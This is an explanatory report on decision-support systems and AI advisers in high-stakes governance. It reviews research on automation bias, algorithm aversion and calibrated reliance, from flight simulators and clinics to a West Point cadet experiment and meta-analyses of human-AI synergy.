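# Decision-Support Systems for High-Stakes Global Governance: What They Need, and the Risk of Relying on Them Too Much

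## What decision-support tools are and what it means to over-rely on them

A decision-support system is a tool that informs a decision, or ranks or recommends options, while a person or body formally makes the decision. Suppose a foreign minister has an hour before she votes on sending peacekeepers to a country where a ceasefire is weakening. An aide gives her a page of output from a computer model, which estimates a 30% chance that fighting will resume within three months. The model is a decision-support system because she still casts the vote. She is also the decision owner, the named person or body that answers for a decision made with a tool's help. If the same estimate triggered the deployment without a vote, the model would have replaced her decision.

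The term "decision-support system" came out of management research in the early 1970s, where it meant an interactive computer system for problems too loosely structured for a computer to solve alone. Governments and international bodies now use such tools on questions of war, debt, famine and treaty terms. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, uses a similar definition for armed conflict. Its *Algorithms of war* (2023) describes computerised tools that aid human decisions by displaying or analysing data, and sometimes by making recommendations or predictions. The possible uses it lists include informing decisions about whom to attack, whom to detain and for how long.

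The minister still has much to decide after the model gives its forecast. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, split a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. They define prediction as filling in missing information from the available data, and judgment as deciding what the possible outcomes are worth. Let p be the chance that fighting resumes, L the loss that the peacekeepers would prevent if it does, and C the cost of sending them. Sending them is worthwhile when p × L is greater than C, which means p must be greater than C/L. A minister who puts L at five times C needs a chance above 20%, so she votes yes on a forecast of 30%. A colleague who accepts the same forecast but puts L at twice C needs a chance above 50%, so he votes no.

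Officials can sometimes settle that ratio beforehand and write down a trigger, which is a threshold at which a forecast or measurement sets off an agreed action. Goldfarb and Lindsay use medicine to show where this works. Some diagnoses lead to one clear treatment, which a software developer could specify once for everybody, but diabetes and depression need a new judgment for each patient. Peacekeeping votes also seem to need a new judgment each time.

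### Five things a tool can hand over

A simulation works out what follows from a set of assumptions. The minister's staff might run one in which 5,000 troops arrive within six weeks and both armies keep their present supplies. The result applies only under those assumptions, and the simulation alone does not show how likely they are to be true.

A warning is a signal that an event is happening or about to happen. It needs immediate attention, which leaves little time to check it. It may also be a false alarm, in which case the event is not happening or does not follow.

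A forecast assigns a number to a future event, like the 30% on the minister's page. Forecasts are the easiest output to grade if someone keeps a record of them and their outcomes. About three in ten of the events forecast at 30% should occur.

A ranked list puts options, targets or recipients in order. Ranking them requires weighing some things against others, such as lives against money or this year against next, so the list reflects a judgment even when the screen shows only the order.

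When an official asks a large language model, a program that generates text, what to do, it produces advice in prose. One fluent paragraph can mix a fact, a forecast, a preference and a recommendation, and the reader has to separate them. Such advice fits poorly into the division that Goldfarb and Lindsay drew in 2020 between prediction and judgment, because it combines the two.

In practice, these kinds of tools overlap. A forecast becomes a warning when it crosses a threshold someone has chosen, and a language model may summarise a simulation for a minister who never sees the assumptions behind it.

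As that last case suggests, a tool can sway a decision by choosing what the decision owner sees, even when she makes the final choice. In their review *Trust in automation*, the engineers Lee and See count technology that "actively selects data" as automation, alongside technology that makes decisions or controls processes. Suppose the minister's page lists three options: a full force, a small observer mission, or nothing. She chooses freely among the three and never considers delaying the vote by a week, because the page does not mention it.

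Van Rooy (2024), in *Human–machine collaboration for enhanced decision-making in governance*, describes five levels of automation, from a machine that offers options to one that acts without informing anybody. Anchoring, the tendency to favour whatever comes first, can appear even at the lowest level. In Van Rooy's hypothetical example, a policymaker considering several plans for an urban site may come to favour the one at the top of the list. This can happen even when the tool works properly and every plan is sound. The person is still responsible for the decision. In a submission to the United Nations, the ICRC holds that the humans who use a system must comply with the law, and that they remain accountable for judging whether an attack is lawful.

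### Relying too much, and too little

Automation bias means relying on an automated aid more than its reliability warrants. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) notes that people may favour a system's output even when other information contradicts it. *Automation*, a report to NASA by the psychologist Skitka, divides the resulting mistakes into two types. Experimenters have measured how often these occur in flight simulators and elsewhere.

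An omission error is failing to act because the tool gave no alert. For example, a ministry's unrest monitor shows nothing, so the duty officer doesn't check the local newspapers, which are reporting a coming general strike. A commission error is following the tool's wrong advice despite available evidence against it. For example, the monitor flags a coup, and the ministry orders an evacuation even though its ambassador is reporting by telephone that the streets are quiet.

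To find automation bias, an investigator has to show that a decision-maker gave a tool more weight than its record deserved, given what else she knew at the time. A bad outcome is not enough to prove this. If a tool is right nine times in ten and a minister's other sources are right six times in ten, she should usually follow the tool, and about one time in ten she will be wrong even though she decided reasonably. Investigators who work backwards from a disaster can easily miss this.

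The opposite of over-reliance is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting an aid's advice even though it is more reliable than the alternative. For example, a minister might dismiss a model's forecast because the model missed last year's coup, and instead trust an adviser who has missed three. This does harm too. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review of forecasting methods, finds strong evidence that certain tools improve foresight, though it calls much of the literature immature.

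Calibrated reliance means following advice when it is likely to be right and rejecting it when it is likely to be wrong. For example, a minister might accept a model's estimate of food prices, where it has a long track record, but set aside its estimate of who will succeed a dying president, where it has none. Researchers call it augmentation when people with a decision aid do better than people alone. Synergy is a harder standard, because people with the aid must also do better than the aid alone. A minister who overrules a good forecast at random may still do better than she would unaided, but worse than if she had accepted the forecast.

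### Trust, practice and the person left in charge

Trusting a tool is different from relying on it. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach her goals when she is uncertain and vulnerable, whereas reliance is a behaviour. Beliefs about a tool shape trust, and trust shapes intention, but whether a person acts on that intention depends on circumstances. The minister may distrust the forecast and rely on it anyway because she has an hour and no other estimate. Or she may trust it and vote the other way because a coalition partner is threatening to leave. A survey of how far officials trust a tool is therefore weak evidence of how they use it.

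Lee and See give examples of both failures. When the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*'s automated navigation malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and undermined the potential gains from automation. Lee and See also consider how closely trust matches the abilities of a system's individual parts. A person with one opinion of "the model" as a whole has what they call trust of low specificity, and will rely equally on its strong and weak parts.

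Well-placed trust does not help much if the person in charge can no longer do the work. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, made this point about process plants and flight decks. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, including the rare, hard interventions. Operators lose the routine work that kept them in practice, so their manual skill fades and they recall knowledge less readily. They also need a running sense of what the plant is doing, and Bainbridge observed that those on manual control might arrive a quarter to half an hour early to acquire it. Someone who takes over suddenly from an automatic system lacks that sense just when something has gone wrong and the job demands more skill than usual. The problem can go unnoticed for years because the first generation of users learned the work by hand.

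Asking the operator to monitor the machine does not solve this. If engineers installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, the operator has no sound basis for identifying its bad decisions. Bainbridge called this task impossible, and added that people can copy numbers into a log without noticing what they are. Human oversight means a person's duty and practical ability to understand, question, override or stop a system. The law can impose the duty, but people need practice to maintain the ability, and automation takes that practice away.

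In a foreign ministry, the desk officers who once drafted their own estimates of whether a ceasefire would hold would lose that skill. After some years of editing a model's estimates instead, they might judge them poorly, and the minister might not find out until the data stopped arriving. Bainbridge recommended that plant operators take manual control for a short time in each shift or, if that wasn't possible, practice on a simulator. She also concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

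### Why a ministry is not a cockpit

Bainbridge's operators worked in plants that ran every day, and much of the later research on over-reliance also comes from settings where similar tasks recur. Larrick and Feiler argue in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience produces expertise only when feedback is immediate and accurate, which requires a predictable task. Kahneman and Klein, who come from research traditions often at odds, likewise argue in *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009) that the quality of intuitive judgment depends on a predictable environment and a chance to learn it.

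Global governance often fails that test. Wars, sovereign defaults and treaty collapses are rare, so neither the minister nor the model has many cases to learn from. She also has too few cases to tell how good the model is. Even if it has called four of the last five crises correctly, coin flips would get at least four out of five right about 19% of the time. Feedback comes late, and her own action can make it hard to interpret. If she sends peacekeepers and the ceasefire holds, she can't tell whether they removed the danger or it was never there, because she can't observe what would have happened without them.

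History can mislead both people and tools when there are few past cases. In *Myth of the AI Oracle*, Brenner (2026), a former head of US counterintelligence policy, recalls that American U-2 spy planes did not fly over Cuba for 38 days in 1962 because officials disagreed about the risk. Without photographs, CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had placed no offensive missiles there, because it had never done anything like that before. Brenner expects a system trained only on past data to tend toward the same conclusion. Since people made this error, it is not a reason to prefer them to tools, but it does suggest that a tool built on the same record may repeat its users' mistake and seem to confirm it independently. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (2026), Brenner is more hopeful about short-term political forecasting, which he expects AI to improve.

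Adversaries can shape the data as well. An engineer who finds a false reading in a cockpit usually looks for a fault, while an intelligence analyst has to ask who planted it. The ICRC warns that opponents may tamper with data to deceive military systems. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect that once a tool predicts one kind of problem well, a clever opponent will change the problem. Even without deceit, governments react to one another's moves. Brenner contrasts this with the weather, where carrying an umbrella does not keep the rain away. A published forecast of war may lead one side to mobilise and so affect the outcome.

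Governments may also disagree about what counts as a good result, whereas a doctor and a patient who disagree about treatment generally both want the patient to recover. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, argued that a plural society has no undisputed public good and that social policies cannot simply be correct or false. They were writing about planning within a society, but the point is at least as strong between states. It also limits when a tool's output can be called wrong. Events can show that a forecast was poor, but a ranked list of who should bear the cost of a debt crisis may have no agreed right answer, so nobody can count commission errors against it except where it rests on false facts. When the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities, they face deep uncertainty, which a single figure at the top of a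 page can conceal.

States also have no common superior to settle their disputes, whereas a hospital has a chief physician, a regulator and a court above it. International courts generally need the consent of the states before them, and no authority can certify a forecasting model for every government in a negotiation. If one side introduces a tool, the other may see it as advocacy. Brenner expects rival AI systems to compete within and between governments, and thinks consensus is unlikely.

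Goldfarb and Lindsay combine several of these differences by sorting military tasks according to whether data are plentiful and whether the judgment is well defined. Logistics has plentiful data and clear goals, and they expect machines to take over much of it. Intelligence and planning have plentiful data but hard judgments, so they see a role for decision support. They consider automating tasks with clear goals but little data dangerous, and give a targeting error as an example. Strategy and command involve little data and hard judgments, and they think people have the advantage there. The minister's vote belongs with strategy and command. AI models have improved greatly since 2020, which weakens any fixed list of what machines do badly, but improving a model does not increase the number of ceasefires it can learn from.

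Evidence from cockpits and clinics therefore applies only partly to global governance. People probably make the same kinds of mistakes in all these settings, since a minister short of time has the same limits of attention as a pilot. But the error rates may differ, because they depend on how often the task recurs, how soon people learn whether they were right, and whether anyone is trying to deceive them. Some jobs resemble a pilot's more than others. An officer at a missile-warning console relies on instruments and drills and works under time pressure, much as a pilot does, though he has never seen the attack he is watching for.

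## Experiments on automation bias, from flight simulators to military cadets

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) simulated a pilot's job in the laboratory to test whether a computer that gives alerts makes people less watchful. They needed a comparison group without the aid, because people who miss an event when the computer gives no alert might have missed it anyway through ordinary inattention.

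Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights lasting a little over eight minutes. They had to follow a moving target with a joystick and press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge went into the red. Half the students also had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid was not completely reliable but that the map and gauges were always accurate, so students who noticed a conflict knew which source to believe.

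According to Skitka's report to NASA, the aid failed to announce six of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). The aided students also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (about 65%), although the correct reading was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

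These students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. They still failed to check it, which fits Lee and See's point that trusting a tool and relying on it are different things. Students who felt that the aid had relieved them of some responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

Across all 100 events in the 1999 experiment, students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 and students without it to 83.68. The paper's abstract reports that the unaided students did better, but that is true only of the events on which the aid failed. Aided students gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked, and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. If they had behaved the same way with a worse aid, the benefit would have disappeared once the aid failed on about one event in five. It would also have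 disappeared if each failure had mattered nearly twice as much as an ordinary event. The experiment gave every response the same weight, but a foreign ministry can't, because an unrest monitor that is right about hundreds of quiet weeks might still be wrong about the week of a coup.

Governments often respond to this kind of risk by adding a second person to check. Skitka tested that idea with 144 more students, 48 working alone and the rest in pairs. The pairs missed as many events and obeyed as many wrong instructions as the students working alone. Telling participants that they must verify every instruction made no difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to the display. Teaching them about automation bias beforehand reduced the average number of wrong instructions they obeyed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on missed events.

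One possible explanation is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when others share a task. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes how people may also loaf when their teammate is a computer. If so, having a second official read the same output may add less protection than a minister expects.

### Pilots, doctors and civil servants

Automation bias also affects trained professionals, not just students in a laboratory. In simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, researchers gave professional pilots a false engine-fire warning, having reminded them beforehand that five other indicators of fire were available. Virtually all of them shut down an engine, according to Aviation Today, although they answered on a questionnaire afterwards that the warning message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

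In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues looked at whether accountability makes pilots more careful. Their attempts to make pilots feel accountable had no significant effect on performance, but pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only when they went back over the results, so it may just mean that careful pilots also tend to feel accountable. The pilots also tended to "remember" seeing expected cues that had not been there. Likewise, an official who tells an investigator why she followed a warning may sincerely describe evidence she never saw.

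Automation bias has been studied more in doctors than in diplomats. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed the research with a focus on healthcare. According to a summary by Ethical Psychology (2026), the effect was robust across 74 studies, and a pooled analysis found that wrong advice from clinical systems raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. This increase is relative, so if doctors made 20 mistakes in 100 cases without an aid, they would make about 25 when given wrong advice. The 26% is not comparable with the 65% in Skitka's flight simulator, which was the share of wrong instructions that people obeyed rather than the increase in their mistakes.

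Goddard and colleagues also note that these systems improved overall performance in most studies, and that people often fail to recognise the new errors the systems cause. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) found in a single experiment that correct alerts sharply reduced prescribing errors, while wrong alerts caused new ones.

Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed the evidence and found automation bias even when people had only one task to do, so the common explanation that people are too busy to check does not cover every case. These single tasks usually involved diagnosis, and checking the advice was laborious. This matters for governments because forecasts of events such as civil war are also hard to check. Lyell and Coiera also warn that few studies reported whether the bias was statistically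 significant against a control group, so the evidence is weaker than the number of studies suggests.

Their review also reports that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied, a finding that Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) single out in *What is Human in Judgment?* *Check the box!*, a paper on AI-based hiring, reports that people who encounter a system's errors during training check it more carefully later, which likely helps explain the difference. Someone who has checked an aid many times without finding an error has little reason to keep checking.

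A more accurate aid can still be safer, even if its users catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose one aid is wrong in 1 case out of 100 and its users follow 80% of its errors, while another is wrong in 20 cases out of 100 and its users follow only 30% of them. The first aid leads to 0.8 wrong decisions per 100 cases and the second to six. But users of the first aid miss most of the rare errors it does make, so a ministry that buys an excellent system needs some way of catching them other than its officers' alertness.

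Experience offers only limited protection against automation bias. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the readers reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The experimenters simulated the system and gave it a high error rate, so these percentages do not predict how often radiologists err in a hospital. They do suggest that an authoritative-looking suggestion can mislead even specialists with many years of practice.

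Language models give advice in prose, which could be more persuasive than a category label or an alarm. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias in diagnosis while using a state-of-the-art language model, even when the model was wrong. The trial extends the older finding to language models but does not settle whether fluent prose makes the bias worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats that as plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

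People can also follow advice selectively, accepting it when it fits what they already believe. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI interactions in public sector decision-making*, call this selective adherence and tested for it in the Netherlands. Members of the public followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the group concerned, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. A later sample of civil servants did not show this pattern. The researchers suggested that a recent scandal over a discriminatory government algorithm had made the officials more alert. Neither group relied more on the algorithm than on the human expert. *Michael is better than Mehmet* examines the same concern in hiring.

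Selective adherence is hard for observers to spot. A minister who accepts only the forecasts that support the policy she already prefers might still accept half of a model's forecasts and reject the other half, which looks like balanced judgment. The model makes her more confident in her decision but doesn't otherwise affect it.

### Friend or enemy: 9,000 people and an adviser

Earlier experiments on automation bias studied people such as pilots and doctors, whose work has little to do with international politics, and most used small samples. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tried to address both problems in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They surveyed 9,000 adults in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were nationally representative of adults, except in Russia and China, where they represented urban adults.

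Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. A guide showed them the identifying features, such as the shape of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five aircraft without a time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. They then completed ten test rounds, in which the aircraft was partly hidden and they had either ten or seven seconds to look at it. In the harder rounds, one of the identifying features was completely hidden.

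After each answer, most participants received a recommendation from a "team member", either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The survey described this adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task (high confidence) or as "still undergoing testing" (low confidence). The experimenters also randomly varied whether the recommendation was right. Participants could then keep or change their answer. Those in a control condition received no advice and could not change their answer.

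Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall as people learned more about it. People who know nothing about AI may be wary of it. Those who know a little may think they understand it before they have learned its limits, an example of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their competence. People who know a lot should rely on it about as much as is warranted. To test this, the researchers combined each participant's factual knowledge of AI, familiarity with AI and experience of using it into a single score.

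The results had roughly that shape. In the statistical model, participants with the lowest score had a 20% chance of changing their answer after advice from the AI. The chance peaked at 25% and fell to 16% for those with the highest score. For familiarity alone, the chance rose more, from 19% to 29%, and then fell to 22%.

The evidence for the falling side of the curve is weaker than for the rising side. In the raw data, switching peaked at a score of about 0.22, close to the average. In the fitted model, it peaked much higher, at about 0.42, although three-quarters of participants scored below roughly 0.31. The 16% figure at the far end therefore depends on a small group of unusually well-informed people. On the factual part, only 25 of about 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions correctly.

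Calling the peak "automation bias" is also problematic, because Horowitz and Kahn counted every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. A participant who misread an aircraft and then accepted a correct recommendation raised the switching rate as much as one who switched from a right answer to a wrong one. A high switching rate shows that people were open to the advice, but showing that they relied on it too much also requires knowing how good the advice was.

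In this experiment, the adviser was right in half of the conditions that included one and wrong in the other half. If the survey assigned those conditions evenly, the adviser was right about half the time, which is no better than tossing a coin when there are only two possible answers. The descriptions of the adviser gave participants no hint of this. At that accuracy, people who ignored the adviser lost nothing on average, so low switching at the bottom of the curve is not evidence of algorithm aversion.

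An analysis in the appendix provides better evidence that knowledge helps. Horowitz and Kahn looked at cases where participants who had done poorly during practice changed their answers in response to AI advice. Only about half of the changes were improvements among those with little background in AI, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most. This measures whether people could tell good advice from bad, which calibrated reliance requires.

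Confidence in their own ability also affected how often participants changed their answers after AI advice. Those who got every practice aircraft wrong did so more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got them all right. The description of the adviser mainly influenced people who already had average or higher trust in AI. Those with less trust paid little attention to how much testing the algorithm had undergone. A ministry that publishes a careful evaluation of its model may therefore persuade only the officials who were already willing to use it.

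### The West Point experiment

Military officers might rely on AI more than civilians do, because they work under time pressure and their organisations are buying these systems quickly. Or they might rely on it less, because they train for decisions in which errors kill people. Kahn and colleagues tested these possibilities by giving the aircraft task to cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They emailed 529 students on a compulsory international relations course and offered a tiny amount of course credit, and 236 completed the survey.

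For comparison, the researchers selected 702 respondents from the 2022 nine-country survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The average age in both groups was about 22.

The cadets knew more about AI than the public did and were more enthusiastic about its uses, but they were also more cautious. Members of the public were more likely to agree than disagree that AI was generally more accurate than humans, by 27 percentage points, while cadets were more likely to disagree, by 7 points.

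| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer after advice, all advisers | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Changed answer, adviser described as extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer, adviser described as still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier AI rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of wrong-advice rounds, adjusted | 8.3% | 18.2% |
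| "Algorithm aversion", as a share of all easier AI rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public did. Descriptive tables elsewhere in the paper give higher rates, 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, but a similar ratio. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. The cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser was described as extensively tested, but whether it was described as a human or an AI made no significant difference. The public responded to neither the claimed testing nor the type of adviser.

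Kahn and colleagues measured how often participants followed wrong AI advice only in the easier rounds, where they could check the aircraft against the guide. The public did so in 9.0% of these rounds and the cadets in 3.9%. These percentages understate the problem because they include rounds in which the advice was right. When the researchers counted only the rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the rates were 18.2% for the public (95% confidence interval 15.0% to 21.3%) and 8.3% for the cadets (4.4% to 12.1%).

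The figures for rejecting correct advice, about 45% for both groups, are much harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues conclude that participants were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept incorrect advice, but their count of rejections seems to include people who had no need to change their answer. Rejecting good advice can still be deadly, and they cite the case of the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

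The cadets completed 516 easier rounds with an AI adviser, and the advice was right in about half of them, or roughly 258. If the cadets identified aircraft about as well as they had in practice, their first answer was wrong in only about 60 of those rounds, the only ones in which they could have rejected a correction. Yet the paper counts 229 cases of algorithm aversion. In most of these cases, the cadet must have already given the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed. The 45% is therefore a very poor measure of how often either group rejected good advice, and it can't support the claim that aversion was more common than automation bias.

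### How much the cadets' advantage proves

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust in AI was better calibrated. They suggest that military education may be one reason, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets clearly followed less of the bad advice, but training is only one of several possible reasons.

The most obvious difference is that the cadets were better at identifying aircraft. They got 77% right during practice, before receiving any advice. The public got 52% right, barely better than guessing, although they had no time limit and learned after each attempt whether they were right. A person who can't identify the aircraft has good reason to listen to an adviser who supposedly can. If the advice is wrong, she makes a mistake, but she hasn't ignored any evidence she understood. Some members of the public may also have put little effort into an online survey,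 whereas the cadets were responding to a request from the director of their course.

To allow for this difference, the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, background in AI and attitudes to it. The cadets' odds of following wrong advice were still about 60% lower than the public's, with an uncertainty range of roughly 20% to 80%. This is a serious but incomplete answer to the objection. Five practice rounds are too few to measure a person's skill reliably. If everyone in the public sample had guessed, luck would have given their scores a standard deviation of 0.22, close to the actual 0.25. Each person's practice score is therefore mostly noise, so adjusting for it removes only part of the difference in skill between the groups.

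The three years between the surveys also matter. Kahn and colleagues point out that identifying an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology, and argue that the average person's understanding of AI has changed little since 2022. The first point is reasonable, but the second is an assumption, and a doubtful one for people in their early twenties, many of whom started using chatbots in those years. The researchers attribute some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI to the later date. A new survey of young civilians could show whether they have changed too. The nine-country curve suggests that more familiarity could either raise or lower their reliance on AI.

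Even if the two groups had been equally skilled and had taken the survey in the same month, the comparison could not isolate the effect of West Point's training. Cadets choose to apply, the academy selects among them, and all of them had been taking courses there for some time before the survey. Researchers could test the training by measuring cadets before and after a course on AI, or by assigning some of them to it at random. Skitka's experiment with student pilots provides some independent support for training, since those who learned about automation bias obeyed fewer wrong instructions. However, that training was specific to the errors in the experiment, and it did not reduce omission errors, which the West Point experiment did not measure.

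The cadets also paid attention to how the adviser was described. Giving more weight to a well-tested system is sensible if the description is true. In this experiment the descriptions were unrelated to accuracy, because the researchers randomly assigned right and wrong advice to both versions. The cadets were responding to a claim about testing that they could not verify. An official who reads in a sales brochure that a conflict-forecasting system has been extensively tested is in much the same position, and her caution will protect her only if someone independent has checked the claim.

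### From cadets to ministers

None of these experiments tested ministers, ambassadors or the heads of international organisations. The Dutch civil servants are closest to that group in occupation, and the cadets are closest in the subject of their decisions. Kahn and colleagues describe their work as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Earlier studies of military samples had looked mainly at attitudes to AI.

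Horowitz and Kahn defend their use of the general public partly by arguing that fairly junior personnel, rather than senior White House officials, identify aircraft. This is a good reason to study ordinary people on that task, but it also means the results may not apply to a head of government. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that future work should examine elites. Kahn and colleagues likewise propose experiments with mid-career and senior officers, who may be more or less prone to automation bias than cadets.

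Senior leaders could be easier or harder to sway than the participants in these experiments. In the nine-country experiment, people who had done well during practice were harder to sway. A minister with thirty years in politics may be as confident with less reason, since she has rarely received quick, clear feedback on her judgments about war. That would make her more likely to reject good advice. But she also depends on other people to read the evidence for her, so she may have no first answer to compare with the model's. Participants in the aircraft task had to give an answer before they saw the advice, but a briefing paper usually shows the minister the model's estimate before she has formed a view.

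A military officer works within an organisation whose rules can override her judgment. Kahn and colleagues point out that standard procedures may instruct military personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An officer who follows such an instruction may judge the algorithm's accuracy correctly and still act on bad advice. In that case the commanders who wrote the procedure made the error, and an experiment on individuals at their screens would not detect it.

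## Experiments on when people decide better with an AI adviser

The experiments on automation bias show how people go wrong with an automated aid, but not whether they make better decisions overall with one. A foreign ministry would want to know that before buying one. The answer depends on whether the standard is augmentation, where people with the aid outperform people alone, or synergy, where they also outperform the aid alone.

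### What several hundred experiments found

In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled experiments on generative AI (programs that produce text, images or code). On average, people with AI did better than people alone (augmentation), by g = 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61), across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Only 54 of the 451 experiments also tested the AI alone. In those, there was no synergy on average, because people with AI did worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better, by g = -0.35 (-0.52 to -0.18), across 171 effect sizes.

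Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If unaided officials average 60 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10, a g of 0.53 means that officials with AI average about 65, and the typical one outscores about 70% of the unaided group. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Researchers can use g to pool essay grades with diagnoses and completion times, but a gain in speed then counts the same as a gain in accuracy.

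The results varied widely between experiments. Sampling error explains only about 7% of the variation in the first comparison and 6% in the second, so neither average predicts much about how well a particular ministry would decide with a particular tool.

AI agents did most of the work in *AutoAnalysis*. The researchers gathered 1,759 records from two databases and twelve earlier reviews, and the agents followed citations to expand the set to 15,495. One agent read the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403 papers. Another looked for the full texts, kept the 420 that qualified, and extracted the averages, standard deviations and sample sizes needed to calculate g.

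To check the agents, the researchers reviewed 30 papers at each stage and had a language model from a different family review another 30. The second model's decisions matched 90% of the agents' decisions on abstracts and 83% on full texts, and it found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. Finding no errors in 30 papers is still compatible with errors in up to about one paper in ten. The researchers describe their own review as a sanity check and warn that different models may make similar mistakes.

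Their earlier analysis, done by hand, gives better reason to believe the result. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, mostly on older kinds of AI. It covered an almost entirely different set of papers and found the same pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23. In both analyses, there were signs that small experiments reported larger gains over people alone, so the true benefit may be lower.

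Synergy can occur even though the average effect is negative. *Addressing the Synergy Gap* (Turchi, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) calls studies that demonstrate it rare. But in 140 (44%) of the 2024 analysis's 315 comparisons of accuracy on decision tasks, the person with AI was more accurate than either the person or the AI alone. Some of those results must be due to chance, but probably not all.

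### Which tasks favoured a gain

In the 2024 analysis, the results depended on the type of task. When people chose among options or gave a number, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.27. When people created something, such as a text or an image, the pair did better by 0.19, but this gain is based on only 34 effect sizes and could be chance. A minister who votes is doing a decision task, while the work her staff do to draft the options is closer to a creation task.

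Whether people or the AI were better alone mattered even more. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (by an effect size of 0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI was better (by 0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which an AI with 73% accuracy helped people with different tasks. People alone judged 55% of hotel reviews correctly as real or fake. The AI's help raised this to 69%, which was still worse than the AI alone. On photographs of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust advice about it.

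In the 2026 analysis, gains over people working alone were larger when the AI alone outperformed people alone, when people and AI divided the work, and when the AI gave an explanation. Dividing the work was also associated with better results compared with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The researchers treat these findings as exploratory because they tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and because experiments that share one feature often share others.

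### The arithmetic of taking advice

Suppose an official is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, her adviser is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 56% of questions (0.7 × 0.8). Only she is right on 14%, only the adviser is right on 24%, and both are wrong on 6%. She has no reason to change her answer when the two agree, so her accuracy depends on what she does when they disagree. Let r be the probability that she adopts the advice when it is right and she is wrong, and w the probability that she adopts it when it is wrong and she is right. Her accuracy with the adviser, J, is then:

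J = 0.56 + 0.14(1 - w) + 0.24r

If she follows the advice in half of all disagreements, r and w are both 0.5 and J is 75%, which is better than she does alone but worse than the adviser. Whenever r equals w, the formula reduces to 0.70 + 0.10r, which never exceeds 80%. An official who can't tell good advice from bad can therefore do better by sometimes deferring to a better adviser, but she can't outperform that adviser, so she never achieves synergy. The hotel reviews fit this account. Accuracy would rise from 55% to 69%, as it did there, if people followed the AI in 78% of disagreements with no idea when it was right.

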